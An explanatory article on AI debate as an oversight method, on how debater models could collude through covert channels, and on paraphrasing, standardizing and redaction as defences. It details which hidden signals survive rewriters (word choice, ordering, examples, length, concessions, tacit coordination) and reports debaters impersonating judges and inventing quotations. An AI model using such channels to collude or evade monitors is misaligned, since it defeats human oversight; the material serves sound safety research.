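# Paraphrasing and message sanitization against covert channels between AI debaters

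## How AI debate works and why debaters might communicate covertly

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two models, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question. A judge, either a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides who wins. The judge could not reliably settle the question alone, and so depends on each debater to find faults in the other's case.

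That help disappears if the debaters collude, acting together against the purpose of the debate, for example by leaving each other's errors unchallenged. They might arrange this through a covert channel, a way of passing information through messages that officially carry something else. One defence is to place a rewriter between them, a program or model that alters each message before anyone else reads it. The rewriter keeps the argument and may destroy any information hidden in the wording. But debaters earn reward at each other's expense, so it is not obvious why they would communicate covertly.

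### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AIs. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a judge reads the whole debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information. Each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so any gain for one is a loss for the other.

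"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge favours it until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration for and against each place. That line is evidence about all the others, because a debater with a better line available would have taken it.

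Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In a mathematical idealization where the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power, perfect play settles any question in the class PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who only checks one model's answers can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. In their one small experiment, an image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two search programs, one honest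 and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest claim won on 88.9% of the images.

### How training works

The 2018 plan was to train debaters by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself and the judge's verdict supplies the reward. Both sides would improve together, as in computer Go. For some years, the evidence came from models without this training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, prompted models to debate on nine tasks and got mixed results. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model by self-play, and the judge's accuracy on reading-comprehension questions rose by four percentage points.

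*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates current practice. One Gemini model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who critiques her solution. The judge, a weaker Gemini model that stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Each debater reasons before writing, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. Training picks one turn, holds the earlier turns fixed, samples several alternative responses for it, and adjusts the shared model towards the ones that scored well.

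Debate's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained with the judge but no opponent and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers. More usefully, debate stayed near its peak, while the model without an opponent got steadily better at fooling the judge and worse at mathematics. Debate needed a limit on the length of critiques to achieve this, because without one Bob won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text.

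*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training is useful only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed debate rules for questions that break down stably into smaller ones. Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes the literature for neglecting the separate question of whether training would lead a model to that strategy.

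### What a pact would be worth

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents debate as a two-player game. If the judge sides with the first debater with probability *p*, the first debater receives *p* and the second receives 1 − *p*. Suppose Alice and Bob have each made one error, and each can either expose the other's error or stay silent. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with Alice's listed first.

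| What the debaters do | Judge's reward only | Plus a shared bonus of 0.2 | Plus a shared bonus of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expose | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice exposes, Bob stays silent | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Alice stays silent, Bob exposes | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Both stay silent | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9 |

If only the judge's reward is at stake, Alice does better by exposing than by staying silent, whatever Bob does. She gets 0.5 instead of 0.2 if Bob exposes too, and 0.8 instead of 0.5 if he stays silent. Bob faces the same choice. If they agreed to stay silent, each would get 0.5, the same as if both exposed, and either could gain 0.3 by breaking the agreement. No other agreement, including taking turns at winning, could leave both better off, because their payoffs always add up to 1. Irving and colleagues considered debaters that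 remember earlier debates and concluded that repetition does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game.

The bonus columns add a payoff that both debaters value but the judge does not award. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, write a debater's full objective as Φ + λΨ, where Φ is success at the official task, Ψ is some further effect of the interaction, and λ is the weight the debater puts on it. They use this to study a single debater that leaks information to the judge through its choice of claims, in a protocol with cross-examination. The same formula covers collusion if Ψ equals 1 when both errors get past the judge and 0 otherwise, which makes the bonus λ. A model might value this outcome if it had acquired a goal that extends beyond the round, such as getting flawed code accepted. If the code were accepted, both copies of the model would achieve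 that goal, whoever won the debate.

A bonus of 0.2 produces a prisoner's dilemma. Each debater gets 0.7 if both stay silent and 0.5 if they expose each other, but either can get 0.8 by exposing a silent opponent, so the pact fails in a single round. Repeated rounds can sustain it. A debater that breaks the pact gains 0.1 now but loses 0.2 in every later round if the other retaliates by exposing from then on. Silence therefore holds if the chance of another round is always at least one in three and the debaters can remember or recognize what happened before.

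With a bonus of 0.4, neither debater gains by breaking a joint silence, which gives each of them 0.9. Mutual fighting is also stable, because a debater that falls silent alone drops to 0.2. Each debater's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Silence is the better choice for Alice only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob will also be silent (for a bonus of λ, the threshold is 0.3/λ). The rules of debate don't provide that confidence, but a hidden message could.

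A badly designed reward can create the shared interest by itself. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but argued against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to score them by, so the two could agree on statements that sound consistent and are all false. They also described a debater that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides "win forever". Punishment adds a reason for secrecy. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, split an agent's objective into a main goal and a set of conditions on how it may pursue that goal. If collusion serves the main goal, and breaches of the conditions are penalized only when an overseer notices them, then secret collusion scores higher than either honest behaviour or open collusion. They point out that this requires no intent to deceive, since optimizing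 a faulty objective is enough.

### Copies of one model

Debaters are usually copies of the same model because copies are evenly matched and need less memory. Kenton and colleagues note that giving Alice and Bob separate weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would double the memory their debate training needs. Separate weights would also remove an advantage that two copies would have in colluding.

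Motwani and colleagues explain that to set up a hidden code, a sender and receiver must settle on a set of possible messages, a rule for encoding them and a rule for decoding them, all without discussing them openly. Strangers would need to agree on these beforehand, but parties who know enough about each other can rely on focal points (also called Schelling points), which are options that stand out, so that each party expects the other to pick them. Two copies of the same model are about as well suited to this as any pair could be. If one copy would naturally hide a signal in the first word of its second paragraph, the other would probably look there.

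The debaters may also coordinate tacitly, acting in step without exchanging any message because they reason alike. Alice notices both errors, concludes that silence suits them both, and infers that Bob, running the same computation on the same transcript, has concluded the same. That inference can carry Alice past the 75% threshold without any hidden message for a rewriter to remove. It is uncertain, since copies receive different instructions for their roles and their outputs are partly random. Still, the possibility of tacit coordination limits what any treatment of the messages can achieve.

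Shared weights could also work against collusion. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier steps, which they expected to make intentional lies trivial to discover. This design would fit poorly with a rewriter, because it would give the debaters a high-bandwidth channel that rewording their messages would not affect.

### The prisoners and the warden

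The standard model of a covert channel is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the scientific study of steganography, the hiding of a message inside text that looks ordinary, to this problem. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. All their letters go through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he detects anything encrypted, so they have to hide the plan inside letters that look innocent. The usual assumption is that Willie knows their method but not the secret key they share.

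A passive warden reads the letters and raises the alarm if he finds a covert message. An active warden alters the letters to try to remove any covert message, whether or not he has detected one. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a postal censor who changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The two words would mean the same thing to an outsider, but the choice between them evidently mattered to the recipient, and the censor had removed that signal without knowing what it meant.

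A rewriter in a debate is an active warden. A second model that reads the transcript for signs of a code is a passive warden, and its job is harder in one respect because it must recognize the code to be useful. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden can block a channel completely if it understands the medium as well as the prisoners do and if the hidden signal separates cleanly from the meaning. A signal hidden in the choice of synonyms separates fairly cleanly, but one hidden in a debater's choice of which flaw to raise does not, because that choice is part of the argument.

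### Measuring a hidden message

Information theory provides a way to compare rewriters by measuring how much information gets past them. Suppose Alice flips a fair coin before the debate. She will leave Bob's error alone if it lands heads and attack it if it lands tails. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ *p*(x) log₂ *p*(x), measures the uncertainty in the outcome, and for a fair coin it is exactly 1 bit. A bit is the uncertainty removed by learning the result of one fair coin flip.

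Alice reports the coin flip by writing "so" for heads and "hence" for tails at an agreed place. Mutual information measures how much Bob learns about the coin X from the word Y he reads. It is his uncertainty about the coin before reading minus his uncertainty after, or I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). If the word arrives untouched, Bob has no uncertainty left and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a rewriter turns every "hence" into "so", Bob learns nothing and the mutual information is 0. If a rewriter leaves the word alone half the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random, the word is wrong one time in four, Bob's remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits, and the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

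Capacity is the largest amount of hidden information, in bits, that can reliably pass through a channel. Formally, it is the highest mutual information achievable by any way of using the channel. Here a fair coin is already the best input, so the capacity is 0.19 bits per word. A debater with a hundred such places in a long argument could send about 19 bits by spreading the message over them with an error-correcting code. Only experiments can settle how much capacity survives when a model paraphrases real text.

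Even a small amount of leaked information can matter. Suppose Bob starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Alice will stay silent. Reading "so" in the rewritten text raises his estimate to 75%, the threshold in the last column of the table, and a second garbled signal that agrees with the first raises it to 90%. The pact may therefore still go ahead even though the rewriter has removed four fifths of the information in each word. Bob would have to believe that the signal was sincere, though, and a debater planning to attack has a strong incentive to fake it, because a silent opponent raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8.

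### How much collusion anyone has seen

Collusion between trained debaters is still only a prediction. Kenton and colleagues mostly describe rivalry. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Their training procedure helps explain why. When several critiques are sampled for the same solution and only one identifies an error, that critique tends to receive more reward, and the update makes the model more likely to expose such errors. This would not work on a model that never exposed the error in any sample, because there would be nothing to reinforce. The metrics they tracked (reward, accuracy and the judge's agreement with the truth) would not directly reveal a hidden message.

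The closest evidence on secret communication comes from agents that were not debating. Motwani and colleagues found that more capable models were better at hiding messages, with a marked jump at GPT-4, and they constructed scenarios in which models tried to collude. GPT-4 is far less capable than the models that would debate today, so the limits Motwani and colleagues found in it provide little reassurance.

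One experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to testing collusion. They told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to steer a weakened judge to the wrong verdict, which meant vouching for Alice's answer when it was wrong. At first Bob missed blatant errors or accepted plainly faulty mathematics, much as a colluding critic would. With training, Alice went back to solving the problems, and accuracy peaked at about the level of ordinary debate, but Bob kept inventing errors that the judge believed. The researchers call this a relatively mild stress test because the models were prompted to mislead. They left the harder case, a model that has learned to mislead, for later work.

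## Where a rewriting step sits in a debate

The forum post *Preventing language models from hiding their reasoning* proposes a rewriting step for AI systems in general, in which a trusted but less capable model paraphrases each output before other copies of the strong model see it. In a debate, the opponent and the judge read each message, and its author sees it again in the transcript before writing the next turn. Which of them should get the rewritten version depends on which hidden messages the designer wants to stop.

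### One round, step by step

In some of their debates, Kenton and colleagues added a third turn in which Alice answers Bob's critique. They used no rewriter. With one added, a round would go like this:

1. Alice reads the question, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends with a clearly marked answer.
2. The rewriter produces a new version of the solution. It has to copy the answer exactly, because the judge rules on whether that answer is right.
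3. The program running the debate stores one version or the other in each participant's history, meaning the text that the participant will see from then on.
4. Bob reads the question and his copy of the transcript, reasons in private and writes a critique. The rewriter alters it, and the program updates the histories again.
5. Alice reads her copy of the transcript and writes a rebuttal, which also goes through the rewriter.
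6. The judge reads its copy of all three messages and votes.

Only the solution and the critique reach an opponent. If the debate has no rebuttal, the critique goes only to the judge. The solution is then the only message that could carry a signal between the debaters, so Alice could propose a pact but Bob could not reply.

### Three arrangements

The first option is to give only the opponent the rewritten text. This interrupts the path from debater to opponent, which the two would need in order to collude, and the judge still reads each argument in its original wording. But Bob and the judge are then reading different documents. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without an opponent, she learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. A rewriter that served only Bob might delete such a remark from his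 copy, leaving him unable to object to it while the judge still read it.

A covert signal can also get around this arrangement if the judge writes to the debaters during the debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a judge summarizes each round before the next one begins. A judge that had read Alice's original wording could unknowingly deliver her signal by repeating part of that wording in the summary, so the judge's messages would need rewriting too.

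Rewriting only for the judge leaves the debaters free to collude, since Bob still reads Alice's "so" or "hence" exactly as she wrote it. It may even make a pact harder to notice, because the judge no longer sees wording that might have looked odd. This arrangement instead addresses influence over the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with a weakened judge, Bob used bold type and capital letters to add force to his bluffs, and a rewriter could remove those. It could also disrupt a code between a debater and the judge. Such a code is conceivable when the two are closely related models, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data.

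The third arrangement sends a single rewritten text to both the opponent and the judge. This interrupts both paths and ensures that everyone argues about the same words. Separate rewrites for Bob and the judge would interrupt the same paths, but Bob might then attack a phrase missing from the judge's copy. With a single rewrite, however, any mistake by the rewriter reaches both of them. If the rewriter drops a condition from Alice's proof, Bob can win by pointing out the gap, and the judge has no original to check.

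The table shows which paths each arrangement interrupts. A path is interrupted if every message on it goes through the rewriter, though some hidden information may still get through. The last row extends the third arrangement to the author's own history.

| Who gets the rewritten text | Debater to opponent | Debater to judge | Debater to own later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent only | Interrupted, unless the judge writes to the debaters | Open | Open |
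| Judge only | Open | Interrupted | Open |
| Opponent and judge | Interrupted | Interrupted | Open |
| Opponent, judge and author | Interrupted | Interrupted | Interrupted |

### Has anyone tried it?

No known experiment puts a rewriter between opposing debaters to block a covert channel. The closest work is on "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem to reach a better answer together. Motger and colleagues reviewed 141 studies of it, containing 151 distinct designs. In 86.1% of the designs, agents receive each other's messages word for word. In another 10.6%, they receive summaries, mainly to reduce length and cost.

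These designs include rough counterparts of all three arrangements. One gives the judge only a summary written by a separate agent. Another lets agents read full answers from their own group but only the viewpoints of agents outside it. Several replace the full dialogue with a compact summary that the agents share. Motger and colleagues report that summarizing can cut communication substantially while results stay competitive, so a debate can evidently still work when its messages are altered. But these agents were cooperating and had no reason to hide anything, and the studies measured accuracy and cost, not how much covert information a summary would remove.

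*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) describes a redaction step. The standard prompt shows an agent its own last answer under one heading and the other agents' answers under another. The anonymized prompt removes those labels and lists the answers in random order. This is meant to reduce bias based on who wrote each answer, and the shuffling would also destroy any signal carried by the order. Opposing debaters could not use the whole method, because each debater must be able to identify its own case.

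Debaters also sometimes revise their own messages. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a debater receives a critique of its draft and rewrites the argument before the judge sees it, with instructions not to reveal that a critique existed. This does not defend against a covert channel, because the debater still chooses the final wording. The debaters put quotations from the source text inside tags, and each must match the source exactly, so a rewriter would have to leave the quotations unchanged.

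### What the debater remembers

Holland and colleagues define a participant's history as the messages it has sent or received. In a debate with a rewriter, Alice's history by that definition would contain her original wording, and Bob's would contain the rewritten version. Kenton and colleagues instead insert the transcript so far into each debater's instructions. If a rewriter overwrote that transcript, Alice would see a version of her argument that she had not written. Either design is easy to build. For example, the prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) has separate slots for a model's own previous response and its peers' responses, so a designer could fill them with different versions.

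If Alice keeps her original wording, she can leave notes for herself in its phrasing, such as which of her steps she knows to be wrong. These notes could carry a plan into her rebuttal, because her rebuttal prompt in Kenton and colleagues' design contains the question and the transcript but has no separate place for the private reasoning behind her first turn. Bob will also quote the rewritten text, so Alice will see him attribute words to her that she never used. Kenton and colleagues saw Bob invent quotations when the judge was weak, and Alice would be unable to tell an invented quotation from a rewritten one.

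Giving Alice the rewritten text solves both problems, but she may then defend a distortion as her own argument. It is uncertain whether she would notice. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models by altering their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) in half of the cases and asking whether anything had changed. Even when warned that changes were possible, the models mostly did only slightly better than chance. When told that one step had been paraphrased, they found it in only a few per cent of cases. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

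Those results may not carry over to debaters. Napa and colleagues point out that earlier studies found that models could recognize their own final outputs, and a debate message is closer to a final output than to a chain of thought. They could not test the leading closed models, because outsiders cannot insert reasoning into them, and they did not train any models. A debater trained against a rewriter for thousands of rounds would have many more chances to learn how it changes text.

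A third option is to show Alice both versions. She could then use her rebuttal to correct any distortion, but she could also see which of her signals had survived and use those next time. If the rewriter is accurate, it seems safer to give her only the rewritten text.

### Keeping the originals for audit

The designer can still store the originals where no debater can read them. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give two reasons for storing original chains of thought. A paraphraser might cut something true and revealing that a model may mention but did not need for its reasoning. An overseer can also run the model with and without paraphrasing on a sample of tasks and look for substantial differences in the results.

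An experimenter could run a similar comparison for debate by planting errors in Alice's solutions and counting how often Bob exposes them in the original and rewritten versions. If he exposes more of them after rewriting, something in Alice's original wording was probably stopping him. If the rewriting had only made the solutions less clear, he would tend to expose fewer. Sheffield and colleagues warn that spot checks suit frequent, subtle sabotage but could miss a model that used hidden reasoning only for a few high-stakes acts.

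The archive of original messages has to stay out of the debaters' memory, because it would give them an unaltered record of past signals. Motger and colleagues found that 2.7% of designs let agents carry information from one debate to the next.

### Private reasoning and how often to rewrite it

Rewriting Alice's private reasoning might stop her from planning in a code that an overseer cannot read, but it does not block any channel from her to Bob or the judge, because neither of them sees that reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a setup in which a separate model, whose weights stay fixed during training, rewrites the reasoning before the main model continues or answers. If the reasoning drifts into a private language, the paraphraser garbles it and the main model does worse, which pushes training back towards readable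 text.

The same training could also teach the main model a code that survives the paraphraser. The *Roadmap* suggests adding the paraphraser only after training, or training with one paraphraser and then switching to a very different one. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, also assume that the defender trains the paraphraser after the main model's weights are frozen. The problem applies to messages too, because training adjusts Alice according to how the judge responds to the rewritten text, and so rewards whatever wording works best after rewriting.

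The timing of paraphrasing also matters. Sheffield and colleagues consider how much sequential reasoning a model can do without passing through readable text, and they explain why infrequent paraphrasing does little to limit it. Suppose Alice's chain of thought hides a twelve-step calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. If the paraphraser runs only after the chain is complete, Alice has already finished all twelve steps and can write the result openly, in a sentence such as "I should draw attention to the second lemma." The paraphraser destroys the hidden steps but keeps that sentence, because its meaning is plain.

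If the paraphraser rewrites Alice's text after every step, she loses the hidden result of the first step before she can start the second. If it rewrites after every third step, a hidden calculation can run for at most three steps before she must state the result openly or lose it. This assumes that each rewrite removes all hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt make the same case for paraphrasing at several points in a long chain of reasoning, so that each part can carry only a little hidden information.

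Frequent rewriting takes a lot of computation. A model normally reuses its saved intermediate computations for text it has already processed, but Sheffield and colleagues note that it can't do this after paraphrasing. The saved computations came from the original wording and could preserve what the paraphraser removed. Because of the extra computation, they would reserve the method for important security uses. Even rewriting every step would fail against a model that carried its reasoning forward in internal states instead of words.

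An early test found little sign that models relied on hidden reasoning of this kind. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) paraphrased increasing portions of a model's chain of thought and let the model finish it. On most tasks, agreement with the original answer rose smoothly as the paraphrased portion grew. If the wording had carried important hidden steps, paraphrasing part of the chain should have disrupted them, and agreement should have stayed flat or fallen. However, the test used 2023 models, and Sheffield and colleagues consider it unclear how well current models would cope with having their reasoning paraphrased.

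The rewriter has to process every message between debaters, because they may need to pass only a single bit to form a pact. If it processed a random half of the messages and Alice repeated her signal in three messages, Bob would have an 87.5% chance of receiving at least one of the three unaltered.

### What gets past every arrangement

Tacit coordination gets past because it needs no message. Motwani and colleagues tested models on the skill it depends on, identifying simple Schelling points.

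A message's length can carry information even if the rewriter replaces every word. A rewriter that preserved the exact word count of messages up to 150 words long would let through up to log₂ 150, or about 7.2 bits, per message. Kenton and colleagues' word limits of 50 to 150 words restrict how much information length can carry but don't eliminate this channel. Padding or trimming every message to the same length would eliminate it. A debater's reply time could also carry information, which the program can prevent by releasing messages on a fixed schedule.

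A concession is harder to deal with because it is part of the argument. If Bob writes that he can find no flaw, an accurate rewriter must keep that statement, and Alice learns that he has not attacked. The debate rules in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid concessions. That removes the signal but also prevents an honest Bob from confirming a correct solution. A colluding Bob can still raise a weak objection instead of the serious one.

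Rewriting must also preserve the answer a debater defends. If Alice could plausibly defend either of two wrong answers, her choice can therefore send Bob one bit. The rules in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* close this channel by assigning each debater a statement and requiring the debater to defend it to the end. Kenton and colleagues could not assign answers this way because they were training Alice to find the right one herself.

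## What paraphrasing, standardizing and redacting do to a message

Any choice that makes no difference to an argument can carry a hidden message. If *k* wordings would serve Alice equally well, she and Bob can agree on a different secret meaning for each, and she can then send him up to log₂ *k* bits by choosing one. A choice among eight synonyms, for example, can carry 3 bits. When Alice makes several independent choices, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add.

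The full log₂ *k* bits are available only if Alice uses all the wordings equally often. Suppose honest debaters write "so" nine times out of ten and "hence" the rest of the time. If Alice keeps to those proportions to avoid suspicion, each choice between the two words carries at most 0.47 bits. A long text can still carry many bits. Roger and Greenblatt calculated that answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, averaged 783 bits of entropy in about 1,270 characters, counting variation in content as well as wording.

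### How a rewriter removes a choice

Suppose Alice sends 2 bits by picking one of four equivalent wordings, numbered 1 to 4. The table shows what four rewriters would do to her choice.

| Rewriter | What Bob reads if Alice writes 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | 1, 1, 1 or 1 | 0 |
| Fresh random choice | Any of the four, with equal probability, whatever she wrote | 0 |
| Partial merging | 1, 1, 3 or 3 | 1 |
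| One-to-one substitution | 3, 1, 4 or 2 | 2 |

With a fixed form, Bob reads the same text whatever Alice wrote, and with a fresh random choice, the text depends only on the rewriter's draw. The substitution changes every message, but Bob can reverse it once he has worked out the rule. A rewrite can therefore look completely different from the original and still carry just as much hidden information.

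A substitution removes the information if the rewriter draws a new secret substitution for every choice. If the rewriter uses the same one throughout a message, Bob can still see whether Alice made the same choice twice. In general, a rewriter removes everything hidden in the wording if its output has the same probability distribution for any two messages with the same meaning.

A rewriter that must put messages into a fixed form is easier to check than one that chooses its wording at random, because anyone can see whether a message follows the form. A single message doesn't show whether the rewriter chose its words at random, so a compromised rewriter could use its choice of words to send signals of its own.

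### The data-processing inequality

Let X be Alice's secret, Y the message she writes and Z the rewritten version. If the rewriter has no access to X except through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

By the data-processing inequality, processing a message, whether by a fixed or random method, cannot increase the information it carries about the secret. The two sides are equal when the rewrite preserves all the information Y carried about X, as the one-to-one substitution does.

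So a second rewriter cannot restore information that the first one removed, though it may not remove any more. Bob's decoding is another processing step, so his guess X̂ satisfies I(X;X̂) ≤ I(X;Z). Measuring what one decoder recovers therefore gives only a lower bound on how much information got through.

The inequality can fail if the rewriter has another source for the secret. Suppose X is the location of an error in Alice's proof. A rewriter that can find the error on its own might word that step more cautiously, and Bob would learn something that Alice's wording had not revealed.

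A rewriter can also make existing information easier to use. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure usable information by how much a message improves the decisions of readers with limited abilities. In their example, a message in French is useless to readers who understand only English. Translating it would add no information in the sense of the inequality, but a great deal of usable information. Similarly, a rewriter that tidied a clumsy signal might help Bob read it.

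### One message through all three operations

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a program's test for prime numbers is correct. The test accepts every odd number above 1 and rejects everything else. Alice writes: "The test is wrong. It accepts 15, which is 3 × 5. It rejects 2, which is prime."

She could have written this as running text or as a list. She could have replaced "wrong" with "incorrect", "faulty" or "flawed". The verdict could come before or after the evidence, and the two faults could come in either order, which makes four orders. She could have used 9, 21, 25, 27, 33, 35 or 39 instead of 15. These choices give 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 256 versions, enough to carry 8 bits.

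A paraphraser working sentence by sentence might produce "The test is faulty. It lets through 15, which is 3 × 5. It turns away 2, which is prime." If it picks the adjective at random, it removes 2 bits and leaves 6. A paraphraser that also randomized the layout and order would leave only the 3 bits in the example.

Standardizing could turn the message into a form such as "Verdict: incorrect. Wrongly accepts: 15. Wrongly rejects: 2." Every version would then have the same layout, wording and order, so again only the 3 bits in the example would remain.

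To redact a message, the rewriter needs a rule about what the recipient can do without. One failing case is enough to prove the test incorrect, so the rewriter could delete the sentence about 15. That removes the 3 bits in the example. It also removes 1 of the 2 bits in the order, because only one fault is left to place. The other 4 bits survive unless the rewriter standardizes the remaining text.

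| Choice | Options | Bits in the original | After sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing | After standardizing | After redacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wording | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Order | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Example | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 256 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Alice's choice of example is the hardest to remove without deleting the example itself. The rewriter could substitute the smallest suitable number, 9, but it would have to know that 9 proves the same point. And if Alice had cited 17 by mistake, the substitution would correct her error before Bob could expose it. Roger and Greenblatt suggest an evaluator that penalizes a model for unusual examples, such as any that isn't the first on the topic's Wikipedia page. Here Alice would lose reward for citing any number but 9, so she would have a reason to standardize the example herself.

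Eight options is a conservative assumption. If Alice could use any suitable number below one million, she would have 421,502 options, and her choice could carry 18.7 bits.

Redaction also has to leave no visible gap. If the rewriter marks each deletion, Alice can send a bit by including or omitting a sentence that she expects it to delete. Deleting at random works less well than following a rule, because it removes as large a share of the argument as of the hidden message. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn describe mail censors who randomly deleted innocent-looking sentences, or whole paragraphs, to stop secret messages. If each sentence carries one hidden bit and the reader can see where sentences are missing, deleting a quarter of them leaves three quarters of the capacity.

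### Prompts, pieces and temperature

When the rewriter is a language model, the prompt largely determines which parts of a message it changes. Roger and Greenblatt told their plain paraphraser to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. Such an instruction can preserve a fact planted to carry a hidden message. In one of their examples, a story mentions a town called NNOLMH, a name that encodes a 30-bit message, and the paraphrase keeps the name.

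Paraphrasing can also preserve the order of items in a message. In another of their examples, the paraphraser was given a question and an answer listing ten benefits of exercise. It reworded all ten but left them in the same order in a numbered list. Ten items can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so if every order were equally good, the choice of order could have carried up to 21.8 bits.

A more aggressive prompt could require the rewriter to reorder points, merge sentences and replace examples. This would probably remove more hidden information, but with a greater risk of changing the argument. The rewriter needs to see the whole message to make such changes. Rewriting one sentence at a time makes each change easier to check against the original, but it preserves the order of the sentences and usually their number.

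Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next word, so the same message always produces the same rewrite. Two differently worded messages can still produce different rewrites, so this is not the same as standardizing. At a higher temperature the model picks words at random, but the probabilities still depend on the message's wording, so the rewrite is not independent of it.

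In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, to rewrite responses, and compared sampling at temperature 0.8 with always taking the most probable word. One of their codes hid one to four bits in a response through the choice of synonyms. Sampling stopped this code no more reliably than taking the most probable word. However, the senders used fixed codes and were not trained against the rewriter.

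Whether the rewriter processed every response mattered much more. Rewriting every response prevented full recovery of 103 out of 104 synonym-coded messages. Rewriting only the responses flagged by a detector set to give few false alarms prevented full recovery of just one, because the detector rarely flagged synonym codes.

### Characters, numbers and templates

Some cleaning needs no language model. Dimgba and Williams also tested a code made of invisible characters, in which one zero-width character stood for 0, another for 1, and two more marked the beginning and end of the message. Their cleaning program put the text into a standard Unicode form, which gives a single encoding to characters that can be stored in several ways, and then deleted all invisible formatting characters. It stopped every message in this code but left the word-choice codes intact.

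Numbers can be standardized in a similar way. A debater can write the same value as "1/2", "0.5", "50%" or "one half", and that choice can carry 2 bits. A program can remove them by converting every form to a decimal. Each unneeded decimal digit can carry another 3.3 bits, which rounding removes. To round correctly, the program would need a way to determine how much precision the argument requires.

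A fixed argument template goes further. It might require a claim, the evidence for it and the step under attack, always in that order. This removes the choice of layout and order, but any free-text field still leaves a choice of wording. The template must also stay readable to humans. Motger and colleagues report that agents in some cooperative designs exchange intermediate representations instead of sentences, with gains of 0.5–5.0% over debate in natural language. Humans cannot read these representations, so using them would make hidden messages harder for an overseer to find.

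Regeneration from an outline is the most drastic variant. One model reduces Alice's message to an outline, and another writes a new message from the outline without seeing the original. By the data-processing inequality, a secret can then reach Bob only through the outline. If the outline can take *N* forms, at most log₂ *N* bits get through, whatever code Alice and Bob use. For instance, an outline that names one of 16 listed flaws in one of 8 numbered steps carries at most 7 bits. A free-text outline can take too many forms for this limit to be useful.

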